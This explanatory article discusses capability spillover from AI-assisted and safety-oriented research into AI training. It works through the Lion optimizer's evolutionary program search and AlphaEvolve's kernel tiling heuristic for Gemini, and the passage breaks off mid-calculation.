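# AI-discovered improvements to AI training and what they show about capability spillover

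## What capability spillover means and what would count as evidence of it

Training an AI model means using software to adjust the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a body of data. Engineers have designed most of this process by hand, but machines now find improvements to it too. Some improvements come from program search, which generates and tests many candidate programs and keeps those that score best. Others come from research agents, language models that edit code, run experiments and decide what to try next with little human help.

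Capability spillover is the worry that research meant to explain how training works, or to make a model safer, will also help someone build a more capable model. Work meant to reduce a risk would then have helped bring it closer. AI systems that quickly produce a lot of knowledge about training could enlarge the effect.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It is trained on data, mostly text that software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For each token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these values are averaged over the batch. The loss for a token is close to zero when *p* is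 close to 1, and grows as *p* gets smaller.

The software then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest such rule is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*

where *g* is the gradient and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Large runs mostly use something more elaborate. Adam, a very common optimizer, also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides the step by its square root, so that weights with large gradients move more cautiously. The cycle of batch, loss, gradient and step repeats many thousands of times.

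All of this arithmetic runs on accelerator chips through kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. In post-training, which follows this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further on sample answers, human preferences or problems with checkable solutions so that it follows instructions and reasons through tasks. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

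A discovery can enter at any of these points, and where it enters affects the kind of gain it produces. A faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, which makes the finished model more capable only if the developer uses the saved time for more training. A better optimizer reaches a lower loss with the same data and compute, or the same loss sooner. Changes to the data or to post-training can alter which skills the model acquires. Engineers call the whole set of choices (architecture, optimizer, schedule, data and settings) the training recipe, and some searches vary many parts of it at once.

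### A strict sense and a loose sense

In the strict sense, capability spillover is a gain in what models can do that results from work aimed at understanding or safety. People also use the term more loosely for any machine-generated knowledge about training that makes models more capable, whatever the research was meant to achieve.

The best-known discoveries count as spillover only in the loose sense. A program search at Google found the optimizer Lion, and Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found a kernel setting that sped up the training of Gemini. Both came from capability-directed search, meaning a search whose score is speed, cost, loss or task performance. Any success in such a search is a capability or efficiency gain by design, so neither case can by itself be spillover in the strict sense.

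Under the loose sense, every successful search counts as spillover, so the claim that machine-generated knowledge of training raises capability is close to a tautology. How fast those gains accumulate may still matter a good deal, but that is a question about the pace of automated AI development. The strict sense bears on whether a safety team should expect its own findings to speed up the models it worries about, and so whether it should choose its projects or publish its results differently. Lion can support part of the case for expecting this, since it shows that machines can find usable knowledge about training, but it doesn't show whether a search for something else would have found similar knowledge.

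### Where the worry comes from

The older source of the concern is an argument about the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reasoned that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because a ban would need nearly perfect compliance and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought societies could still influence the speed and order of development, and he proposed "differential technological development": slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other technologies. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He treated advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security. He also listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because he thought it would help with the other dangers, which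 is odd given how people use the idea today.

*Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, turned the proposal into a principle for research funders and regulators. The principle requires that people be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change its timing. According to the paper, both are sometimes possible. Automated search makes the first requirement in particular harder to meet, because nobody knows in advance what an agent will find.

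*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, technical safety research extends a "safety range", the level of capability that developers can handle safely, while AI research in general advances a "capability frontier". Safety work that moves both may leave the gap between them as wide as before.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave this problem the name that most later discussion uses, "capabilities externality". It describes a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on a safety metric. The researcher might produce model B, which improves the metric and leaves general capabilities (accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks) unchanged, or model C, which improves both. The extra capability in model C is the externality. Its effect on overall safety is mixed, because a more intelligent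 system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. Truthfulness is one of the paper's examples. A model can become more truthful through better calibration or honesty, but also by knowing more, and increasing a model's knowledge is ordinary capability research.

The paper recommends that researchers report both how far a method improves its safety metric and how it affects correlates of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. It also provides a question sheet for authors, which includes a question about whether the work advances any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, optimization and recursive self-improvement. Researchers looking for a better optimizer would have to answer yes before running any experiments, because optimization is their goal.

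Spillover can be mundane. One example is in a sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in themselves, about a study of whether agents behave morally in text-based adventure games. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the researchers had modified a widely used software library so that it generated text with the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika list this as a contribution to general capabilities research, but discount it because other tools already offered similar speedups.

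### The view that safety and capability are inseparable

Many researchers doubt that anyone can sort work in this way. Part of the disagreement is over what "capability" means. The essay *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes what an AI system can do from how well people can use it to get what they want. Successful safety work raises capability in the second sense almost by definition, since a system that does what its owner intends is more useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that alignment difficulties may slow capability development, because unsafe or uncontrollable systems are hard to deploy or use for automated research. If so, solving those difficulties would speed it up. Others welcome the overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post addressed partly to capability researchers, recommends projects that advance both capabilities and alignment.

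*Safety isn't safety without a social model* makes the bluntest claim, arguing that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines" because companies immediately use any method that makes a system do what its users want, both in products and in internal tools for developers. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. The essay concludes that no technical result is safe in itself, and that its safety depends on who receives it and what they do with it. It does not conclude that safety research is bad or that shorter timelines always are.

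*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the properties that safety benchmarks measure are closely tied to general capabilities. This is evidence of some entanglement between safety and capability, but spillover requires safety work to improve capability. If larger and better models also score higher on a safety benchmark, the most likely explanation is that capability raised the safety score. A correlation across models cannot establish that safety work improved capability.

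The tie between safety and capability is also incomplete. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the ability of image models to detect anomalous inputs against their ordinary accuracy. The two rise together in standard models, but some methods improve detection without making the model more accurate. Adversarial training, which toughens a model by training it on inputs altered to fool it, lowers accuracy on normal images and makes training considerably more expensive. However, they note that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. Safety work therefore does not always raise capability, and a method that lowers capability in one setting may not do so in another, so the amount of spillover has to be judged case by case.

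### Four questions to put to a case

1. **What did the evaluator score?** The evaluator is the automatic test that gives each candidate in a search its score. It is better evidence of what a search was for than the announcement that accompanied it. A project may describe itself as a study of how optimizers work, but if its evaluator rewards lower loss, the search was capability-directed.

2. **Did the result need an explanation to be useful?** A search can return a formula that works and that nobody understands, and engineers can copy it all the same. In that event trial and error produced the gain. If engineers had to know why the result works before they could apply it, then understanding did some of the work. The worry about research into understanding depends on cases of this second sort.

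3. **Did the gain hold at full scale?** Full-size training runs cost too much to repeat thousands of times, so searches use proxy tasks: small, cheap runs that stand in for the large one. Transfer is the question of whether a gain found there survives in larger models, on other data or on other hardware. A gain that vanishes at full scale has added little to what leading models can do.

4. **Who used it, and for what?** A result that sits in a repository has raised nobody's capability yet. It also matters what the users would have done without it, as in the GPT-2 example, where equivalent tools were already at hand.

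In a clear case of strict spillover, the evaluator would score understanding or safety, someone would measure a capability gain, the gain would transfer to a large model, and a developer would use the result to build one. Evidence against spillover would be a safety-directed search whose findings did not improve capability when tested. There will probably be little public information about either. A company has good reason to announce that its AI made training faster and much less reason to announce that its safety team's findings went into the next model, so a shortage of published strict cases is weak evidence of how often they occur.

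### An invented example: an agent that explains loss spikes

Loss spikes are sudden jumps in the training loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter language model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push a model's benchmark results down towards random guessing. Spikes also cost money. Google's PaLM run had roughly 20, according to *COPUS* (2026), and each time the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the offending data. The team behind OPT, another large language model, lowered the learning rate and restarted. In the 375-billion-parameter run that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes, 69% of the spike episodes in the first phase occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded.

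A safety team that wants to know what these events do to a model might ask a research agent to explain them. The agent might produce an account like the one in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025). Under the simple update rule above, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature *λ* by (1 − *ηλ*). Once *λ* exceeds 2/*η*, that factor is larger than 1 in size, and every step overshoots by more than the last. Adam also rescales each step. When gradients stay small for a while, the running average of their squares decays, the steps lengthen, and the effective curvature can cross the threshold. In a small transformer of about 10 million parameters, sustained crossings matched all seven observed spikes. Giving recent gradients more weight in the average reduced the spikes.

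The same inequality also has a practical use. If the effective curvature no longer surges, the learning rate *η* can be raised further before it reaches the limit. This matters because a low learning rate has drawbacks. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that sharply cutting the learning rate prevented spikes in a chemistry model, but slowed convergence and left a higher final loss. Suppose, then, that the hypothetical agent's finding permits a learning rate 50% higher, and that the run reaches its old loss in 10% fewer steps.

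Whether this is strict spillover depends first on the evaluator. If it checked how well the agent's explanation predicted spikes in runs the agent had not seen, then the search was aimed at understanding, and the saved steps are a by-product. A team that scored the agent on the number of spikes removed might have received a different answer. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a trick that eliminates the major spikes by skipping the few tokens with extreme losses, as little as 0.2% of all tokens, but also makes the model learn less well. An agent that found this trick would have met the team's goal while lowering the model's capability.

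The explanation contributed to the gain, though how much is debatable. Anyone can copy the new setting without knowing why it works, and a blind sweep over settings might have found it. But the explanation gives a reason to raise the learning rate and some idea of how far.

The evidence is weakest on scale. The published account covers only the 10-million-parameter model and one with 187 million parameters, and even the larger is about two thousand times smaller than the K2-Horizon flagship. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* also finds that different learning rates cause different types of instability, so fixing one type could expose another. Until someone tries the setting in a large run, the 10% reduction in steps is established only for small models.

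Spillover also depends on who uses the finding. Capability doesn't change if the safety team keeps it as an early-warning tool. But if the pretraining team sees the report, copies the setting into the next large model and uses the saved steps to train on more data, the safety team's research on spikes will have made that model more capable.

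## How program search found the Lion optimizer

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) describes how a team mostly at Google set up the program search that produced Lion, simplified its output into a usable rule and tested the result. The search scored each program by training a small model with it and measuring that model's accuracy or perplexity on held-out data. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The search was therefore capability-directed throughout. The paper gives enough detail to separate what the search contributed from what people did afterwards.

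Researchers had tried to automate the design of learning rules since at least 1994, when one group evolved a rule for a network of four neurons. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to write update formulas and rewarded it for how well a small image classifier performed after five passes through its training data. The search produced formulas including PowerSign and AddSign, and the new formulas raised the accuracy of a larger image model by up to 0.4%. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved entire learning algorithms from empty programs and 65 basic operations. Good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task, yet evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, though only on tiny tasks. The Lion project shared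 several authors with AutoML-Zero and borrowed its evolutionary method, but it kept the model fixed and searched only for an optimizer.

### What the search could change

The search aimed to beat AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the training loop fixed and let the search rewrite one function, `train`. At each step, the loop gives `train` the weights, the gradient, the current value of the learning-rate schedule and two extra variables that start at zero. The function returns new values for the two extra variables and an update, which the loop subtracts from the weights.

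The extra variables are the optimizer's memory. AdamW uses one to store a running average of past gradients and the other to store a running average of their squares. Every candidate had the same two variables, so none could need more memory than AdamW. Candidates could also use these variables in any way, and Lion depends on a change to how a running average is computed. The search by Bello and colleagues could not make such a change because they had supplied it with ready-made running averages to combine.

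Inside `train`, a program is a list of assignments with no limit on its length. Each assignment applies one of 45 mathematical functions to constants or existing variables (the paper's own appendix lists 43). Most are familiar ones such as addition, square root, sine and sign. An important one is linear interpolation,

interp(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (1 − *a*)*x* + *ay*

which gives a running average when *x* is the new gradient, *y* is the old average and *a* is a number such as 0.9. The team also tried loops, conditions and new function definitions in preliminary experiments, but left them out because they brought no improvement.

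There are infinitely many possible programs, and very few are any good. To show this, the team scored 2 million randomly generated programs on a task that needed little compute, and even the best performed much worse than AdamW.

### Evolution from AdamW

The search therefore started from a working optimizer, with a population of 1,000 programs that were all AdamW. It then repeatedly drew two programs at random, copied the one with the better score, mutated the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest program. Because the search removed programs by age alone, even a very good one eventually left the population, though its descendants could remain.

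A mutation could do one of three things:

- insert a new statement with a random function and random arguments
- delete a statement
- change one argument of a statement, either by swapping in another variable or constant or by multiplying an existing constant by a random factor

The random factor was 2 raised to a normally distributed power, so most changes left a constant between half and twice its old value. This let the search tune constants such as the weight decay without changing the program's structure.

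Each mutation affects only one statement, so a larger change has to build up over several generations, and some of its statements do nothing until the others are added. The team therefore let statements with no effect accumulate. By the end of a run, these made up about 70% of an average program.

Runs from the same starting point ended with quite different scores, so the team ran several in parallel. When progress levelled off after about 300,000 programs, they restarted the search from the best program so far, and the score rose again.

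They also compared the evolutionary search with two baselines, each given four times as much compute. One was random search, and the other allowed mutations to change only AdamW's constants, which amounts to carefully tuning the existing optimizer. Both did clearly worse than the evolutionary search. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that the new programs beat well-tuned AdamW on the small task, so the gain there came from changes in structure, not just better constants.

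### Screening the programs, and the cost

Training even a small model takes minutes, and many mutated programs are broken or equivalent to something already tested, so Chen and colleagues screened every program with a method they call abstract execution. The software steps through the program line by line, but passes labels through it instead of actual values. Labels for type and shape let it catch errors such as adding arrays that don't fit together. It can also track which statements affect the outputs and skip the rest when the program runs.

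A third kind of label reduced computation the most. The software gives each input and function a code and combines the codes as it goes through the program, producing a fingerprint of the program's calculation. Two programs that differ only in variable names or useless lines get the same fingerprint. The search stored every score under its fingerprint and checked for a match before training a model. Towards the end of a run, about 89% of new programs were already in this cache, which cut the computation needed roughly tenfold. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

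The proxy tasks were very small. The image task trained a three-layer vision transformer (a version of the language-model architecture adapted to pictures) on a tenth of the ImageNet benchmark, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The text task trained a two-layer transformer that read 32 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 3,000. Either task could finish within 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an older Google accelerator chip.

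Each search used 100 of these chips for about 72 hours. At three trainings an hour per chip, that allows 21,600 trainings, which fits the reported range. With the parallel runs and restarts, the total came to about 3,000 TPU v2 days, ten times the compute of one search. This is a lot for an academic group, and Chen and colleagues list the compute required among the limitations of their method. But a single full-size target task could occupy 512 chips of a much newer generation for days.

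### Meta-overfitting and the funnel

A program that performs best on a three-layer model may be useless for a large one. Ordinary overfitting occurs when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The team observed a similar effect in the program search and called it meta-overfitting. As the programs adapt to peculiarities of the small proxy task, their search score keeps improving, but they get worse on a larger task that wasn't used in the search.

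To measure this, the team tested programs from different points in a search on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, results on the larger task began to decline after only about 15% of the search. In another, the decline began at about 90%, and that run produced the better optimizer. Across 50 runs, the decline began early in half and much later in a long tail of others, and the later runs tended to produce programs that generalized better. Scores on the proxy keep rising throughout, so they can't be used to tell when the decline begins. Choosing the top-scoring program at the end of a search would therefore often have given a worse optimizer than one found earlier.

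Chen and colleagues therefore added a selection stage, which they call funnel selection. They collected promising programs and tested them on a task 10 times larger than the proxy. Only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times larger. This saved compute by eliminating poor candidates before the largest tests.

The funnel only partly closes the gap between the proxy tasks and the final targets. The targets were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies, so a program that passed the 100-fold test still had to work at a scale more than 100 times larger, and on architectures and kinds of data that the search had never included. As another safeguard, the team favored short programs, on the intuition that simple rules generalize better.

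Some searches also returned a program equivalent to AdaGrad, an optimizer published in 2011, and another that resembles AdaBelief, from 2020. When the proxy task used less data, the search was more likely to return programs with stronger regularization, which protects against overfitting. The team chose Lion because it was simple, used little memory and did well in both the search and the larger tests.

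### From 21 statements to six

The raw program behind Lion has 21 statements, many of them unnecessary. For example, near the end it replaces the learning rate with the tangent of a constant and then with the cosine of another number, but no later statement uses either value. An automatic step removed the statements that had no effect, leaving 12. People then reduced these to six in four steps.

1. **The gradient.** The program first limited the overall size of the gradient and then took the arcsine of every entry. The team removed both operations and saw no loss of quality.

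2. **A leftover cosine.** One statement stored a hyperbolic cosine in the variable *m*. The automatic check had kept it because *m* is one of the function's outputs. But the next training step overwrites *m* before using it, so this statement could go too.

3. **A hidden sign function.** Three statements squared *m*, took the square root and divided *m* by the result. The square root of *m*² is the absolute value of *m*, so the quotient is +1 when *m* is positive and −1 when it is negative. The three statements amount to sign(*m*).

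4. **A redundant memory slot.** The program carried a variable *v* from step to step and interpolated twice, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1. Written out, this is

*m* = 0.1*g* + 0.9*v*

*v*(new) = 1.1*m* − 0.1*g* = 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*

So *v* is just a running average of the gradient with a constant of 0.99. The program needs only one memory slot because *m* is a temporary mixture that it doesn't have to keep.

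The last step also changed the rule slightly by rounding the second constant from 1.109 to 1.1. With the original value, the combined constant is about 0.998 instead of 0.99, and the average reaches back over roughly 500 steps instead of roughly 100. Lion's default setting therefore comes partly from human rounding and partly from the evolutionary search.

None of this required anyone to know why the program trained models well. The people who simplified it had to work out what it computed, using school algebra, and then check by experiment that the shorter version performed as well. Lion is a fairly clear case of a result that engineers could use before anyone had explained it.

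### The two update rules

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient *g* and *v* for its square:

*m*(new) = *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v*(new) = *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × [*m*(new) / (√*v*(new) + *ε*) + *λw*]

Here *η* is the learning rate, *λ* sets the strength of the weight decay and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters mainly early in training.

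Lion keeps only *m*, called the momentum:

*c* = *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × [sign(*c*) + *λw*]

*m*(new) = *β*₂*m* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*

Suppose that one weight has a gradient of 0.02 and a momentum of −0.001, with the default values *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.99. The interpolated value is

*c* = 0.9 × (−0.001) + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0011

Its sign is +1, so Lion lowers the weight by exactly *η*, apart from weight decay. With *η* = 0.0001, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4999. The momentum then becomes

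*m*(new) = 0.99 × (−0.001) + 0.01 × 0.02 = −0.00079

The step followed the new gradient, but the momentum is still negative, so if the next gradient is zero, *c* will be negative and the weight will move back up by *η*. A single large gradient can decide the current step, but it barely changes the momentum. In this example, any gradient above 0.009 would have outweighed the momentum, and a gradient of 20 would have moved the weight the same distance as 0.02 did.

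AdamW would take a smaller step here. If the average squared gradient was 0.0001 before this step, AdamW would divide 0.0011 by about 0.01 and move the weight by 0.11*η*. Because Lion moves every weight by the full *η*, it needs a lower learning rate. The shrinkage per step depends on *η* × *λ*, so the weight decay *λ* has to go up to compensate. In their largest language-model runs, Chen and colleagues used a tenth of the baseline's learning rate and ten times its weight decay.

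Optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient existed before Lion. The most similar is signSGD, designed by hand to reduce traffic between machines training a model together. Lion adds separate constants for the step and the memory. The team tested whether this matters by training a small vision transformer on ImageNet with a single constant for both. With that constant set to either 0.9 or 0.99, accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion. PowerSign and AddSign, from the 2017 search, reached 77.4% in the same test.

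The paper gives an intuition for why the rule works, and more formal theory came later. The intuition is that taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, which is a bit like adding noise, and noise can keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. One result fits this idea: a larger vision transformer had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new images.

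### How much memory it saves

Lion stores one value per weight, its momentum, while AdamW stores two averages. For a model with 7.5 billion weights and 2 bytes per stored value, these take up 15 gigabytes with Lion and 30 with AdamW. With 4 bytes per value, both figures double. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists lower memory use as Lion's advantage over the Adam family.

Total memory falls by much less than half, because the chips also have to hold the weights, the gradients and the intermediate results for each batch. Chen and colleagues give an example in which AdamW needs at least 16 TPU v4 chips to train a vision transformer and Lion needs only 8. That model has just 87 million weights, so storing one fewer average saves well under a gigabyte. Presumably the run was at the limit of what 8 chips could hold, and few other runs would need half as many chips after switching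 to Lion.

Lion also does less arithmetic per step. In the team's experiments, it usually ran 2 to 15% more steps per second than AdamW or Adafactor, depending on the task and hardware. Adafactor is a variant of Adam that saves memory by compressing the second average, and the team used it as the baseline for several of their largest models.

### The reported gains

When the paper appeared, Google was already using Lion in a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The published experiments cover images, image generation and text, with gains that vary considerably between them. Other groups have since tested Lion, but the figures here all come from the team that found it.

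| Task and model | Baseline | Baseline result | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet from scratch, ViT-B/16 vision transformer | AdamW | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| The same, with strong data augmentation | AdamW | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet from scratch, ResNet-50 (an older design) | AdamW | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Pretraining on JFT-300M, then ImageNet, ViT-L/16 | AdamW | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| Zero-shot ImageNet, BASIC-L | Adafactor | 85.7% | 88.3% |
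| Generating 256 × 256 images (FID, lower is better) | AdamW | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 7.5-billion-parameter language model, mean of 21 understanding tasks | Adafactor | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The best-known figure for Lion is an up to fivefold reduction in the compute needed for pretraining on JFT, a very large collection of labelled images. The team pretrained vision transformers of several sizes on JFT, trained them further on ImageNet and compared their accuracy with the compute used. The fivefold saving comes from comparing a 305-million-parameter model trained with Lion to a 633-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, and it applies to ReaL, a variant of the ImageNet test. The saving was threefold on the standard test and another variant.

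The gain is smaller when the model size is held fixed. The 305-million-parameter model reached 87.32% on ImageNet after 7 passes through the data with Lion, compared with 87.29% after 14 passes with AdamW. Lion therefore roughly halved the training this model needed, still a large gain for a change of a few lines of code. The rest of the headline figure comes from replacing the larger model with the smaller one.

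The zero-shot result comes from BASIC-L, a model that learns from images paired with text. In a zero-shot test, a model classifies ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Chen and colleagues used Lion to pretrain the image part of BASIC-L and then to train the image and text parts together on 6.6 billion pairs. The model reached 88.3% accuracy, 2 percentage points above the previous best result, but the team tried this only on the largest version of the model.

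To test Lion on image generation, the researchers trained diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. At 256 by 256 pixels, Lion matched AdamW's final score in 2.3 times fewer steps, but its advantage was smaller at lower resolutions. In a separate text-to-image experiment, Lion did not clearly improve the base model.

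Batch size also affects the comparison. When the team varied it for one vision transformer, AdamW did best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096. At about 32,000, Lion led by 2.5 points. Most of the ImageNet comparisons used 4,096, which suits Lion. That choice is reasonable, because large batches are common, since engineers can divide them among many chips. But someone who trains with small batches will probably gain less from Lion, and Chen and colleagues think it probably has no advantage below 64.

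The language results are the most relevant to today's leading models, but they are also the weakest. On two modest datasets, with models of up to 731 million parameters, Lion reached the same perplexity as AdamW 1.5 to 2 times faster, and the speedup seemed to grow with model size. The team then trained models of 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, from a much larger dataset. They saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and the baseline at any point in training, even though perplexity was one of the two scores the search had used to compare candidates. The baseline was Adafactor, so these runs don't directly show how Lion compares with AdamW at that size.

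Lion's models did have slightly higher average scores on question answering and language understanding tasks with one worked example in the prompt. At 7.5 billion parameters, Lion averaged 61.7 over 21 language understanding tasks and Adafactor averaged 61.3. This lead came entirely from one reading-comprehension task, MultiRC, on which Lion scored 59.2 and Adafactor 44.7. On the other 20 tasks, Adafactor averaged about 0.3 points higher. Chen and colleagues call perplexity arguably the more reliable measure, and they suggest that very large, high-quality datasets narrow the differences between optimizers.

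## How AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini

The Lion search changed programs at random and tested them on tiny models. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025, is a program search in which language models write the changes. Its best-known result for AI training is a rule for dividing up the work in one of the kernels used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the rule made this kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models wrote the candidate rules, so Google used Gemini to speed up Gemini's own training.

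### The loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, divides the system into a generator, made of language models, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies. Before a search starts, an engineer provides a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The first program must run, but it can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number. The system then repeats five steps.

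1. **Sampling.** The software draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others that serve as inspiration.

2. **Prompting.** It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with instructions and any background the engineer has added, such as equations or papers.

3. **Editing.** A language model answers with a list of edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the current code and gives the text that should replace it.

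4. **Scoring.** The software applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.

5. **Storing.** The new program goes into the database with its scores, and can become a parent later.

AlphaEvolve selects better programs from its database as parents for new ones. A database that kept only the best few would soon fill up with near-copies, so the design borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of many different kinds, and the other evolves several populations side by side. The Lion search had a cruder safeguard, deleting the oldest program at every step.

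The version described by Novikov and colleagues used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied many candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Engineers could also order the tests by difficulty, so that a program had to pass the easy ones before the system used much computing on it. The Lion team used a similar funnel, but this one operates during the search.

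The main difference from the Lion search is that a language model writes the edits, instead of random mutation generating them. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model has to improve a program that trains an image classifier. Its proposed edit makes the network deeper and replaces Adam with AdamW, with a note that AdamW is generally better with weight decay. Random mutation could have found that replacement only by chance, but the model's training data presumably covered it.

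AlphaEvolve makes better proposals than FunSearch, the predecessor that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, so it needs thousands of samples from a language model rather than millions. It can therefore use much more compute to test each candidate, up to about 100 compute-hours. The team also removed parts of the system on two mathematical problems. Results got worse without the evolutionary database or without background in the prompt, and on one of the problems a small language model did worse than the full mixture of models. The team reports no such experiment for the Gemini kernel, so it isn't clear how much evolution added there beyond asking a good model many times.

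The loop works with any automatic score, such as a kernel's running time or the accuracy of a classifier that detects misuse.

### What tiling a matrix multiplication means

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large matrices. An accelerator chip does this in a special unit next to a small, fast memory, but the matrices are stored in a larger, slower memory. A kernel therefore divides them into rectangular blocks, called tiles. It fetches one tile from each matrix, multiplies the two, adds the product to a tile of the result, and moves on to the next pair.

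The size of the tiles doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, but it does change how much data has to move. Suppose that a kernel multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each, using square tiles with side *t*. It always performs 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. In the simplest scheme, the number of values it fetches from slow memory is

2 × 4,096³ / *t*

With *t* = 128 this is about 1.07 billion values, and with *t* = 512 it is about 268 million. The larger tiles cut the traffic to a quarter, but each one takes up 16 times as much fast memory. If a pair of tiles fills that memory, the chip can't load the next pair while it works on the current one, so the multiplication unit is idle while the next pair loads. Tiles should also divide the matrix evenly. A matrix with 4,100 columns needs nine tiles of width 512, and the ninth contains only four columns of the matrix.

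Kernel engineers had two ways to choose tile sizes. One was autotuning, in which software times many sizes for a given matrix shape and keeps the fastest. This interrupts the researchers' work, and they have to repeat it whenever the shape changes. The other was to write a heuristic, code that takes the shape and immediately returns a tile size. A good heuristic works for any shape but is hard to write. The engineer has to know which tile shapes the multiplication unit handles best, how much memory the neighbouring operations need, which extra operations the kernel also performs and what the compiler will do with the code. These factors interact, and some change with each new chip.

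Google's engineers already had a heuristic that experts had designed. The team gave AlphaEvolve the task of finding a better one.

### How the team tested the candidates

The team automatically collected the matrix shapes that users of the kernel were working with. They used half of these shapes in the search, where each candidate heuristic chose tile sizes for them and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs. They kept the other half to test whether a heuristic worked in general or only on the shapes used in the search.

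Transfer was a much easier problem here than it was for the Lion team, because the evaluator ran the actual kernel on the type of chip that trains Gemini, with shapes from actual use. Some doubt remains because the shapes used in the search and the shapes used for testing came from the same users, presumably over the same period. A later model with unusual shapes, or a new generation of chips, might need another search. Novikov and colleagues also report one average speedup and no separate figure for the test shapes.

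Each candidate heuristic decides only how to divide the kernel's work into tiles. The kernel computes the same product whatever the tile size, apart from tiny rounding differences when it adds numbers in another order. A bad heuristic therefore slows training but doesn't make the results wrong. Because of this property, which Novikov and colleagues call correctness by construction, the evaluator needed to measure only running time.

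They used the same idea for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. There, AlphaEvolve's rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule avoids machines where a job would use up one resource and leave some of the other unused. Google has applied the rule across its whole fleet and reports that it recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources on average. That probably saves more computing than the faster Gemini kernel does, since training Gemini occupies only part of the fleet. The white paper gives this rule in full but only describes the tiling heuristic.

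Google also put the tiling heuristic into production. Its engineers could time the kernel with the tile sizes the heuristic chose, so they didn't need a theory of why those sizes worked well.

### How a 23% speedup becomes a 1% saving

A faster kernel saves time only during the part of training that it accounts for. If the kernel takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, then

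saved share = *f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187*f*

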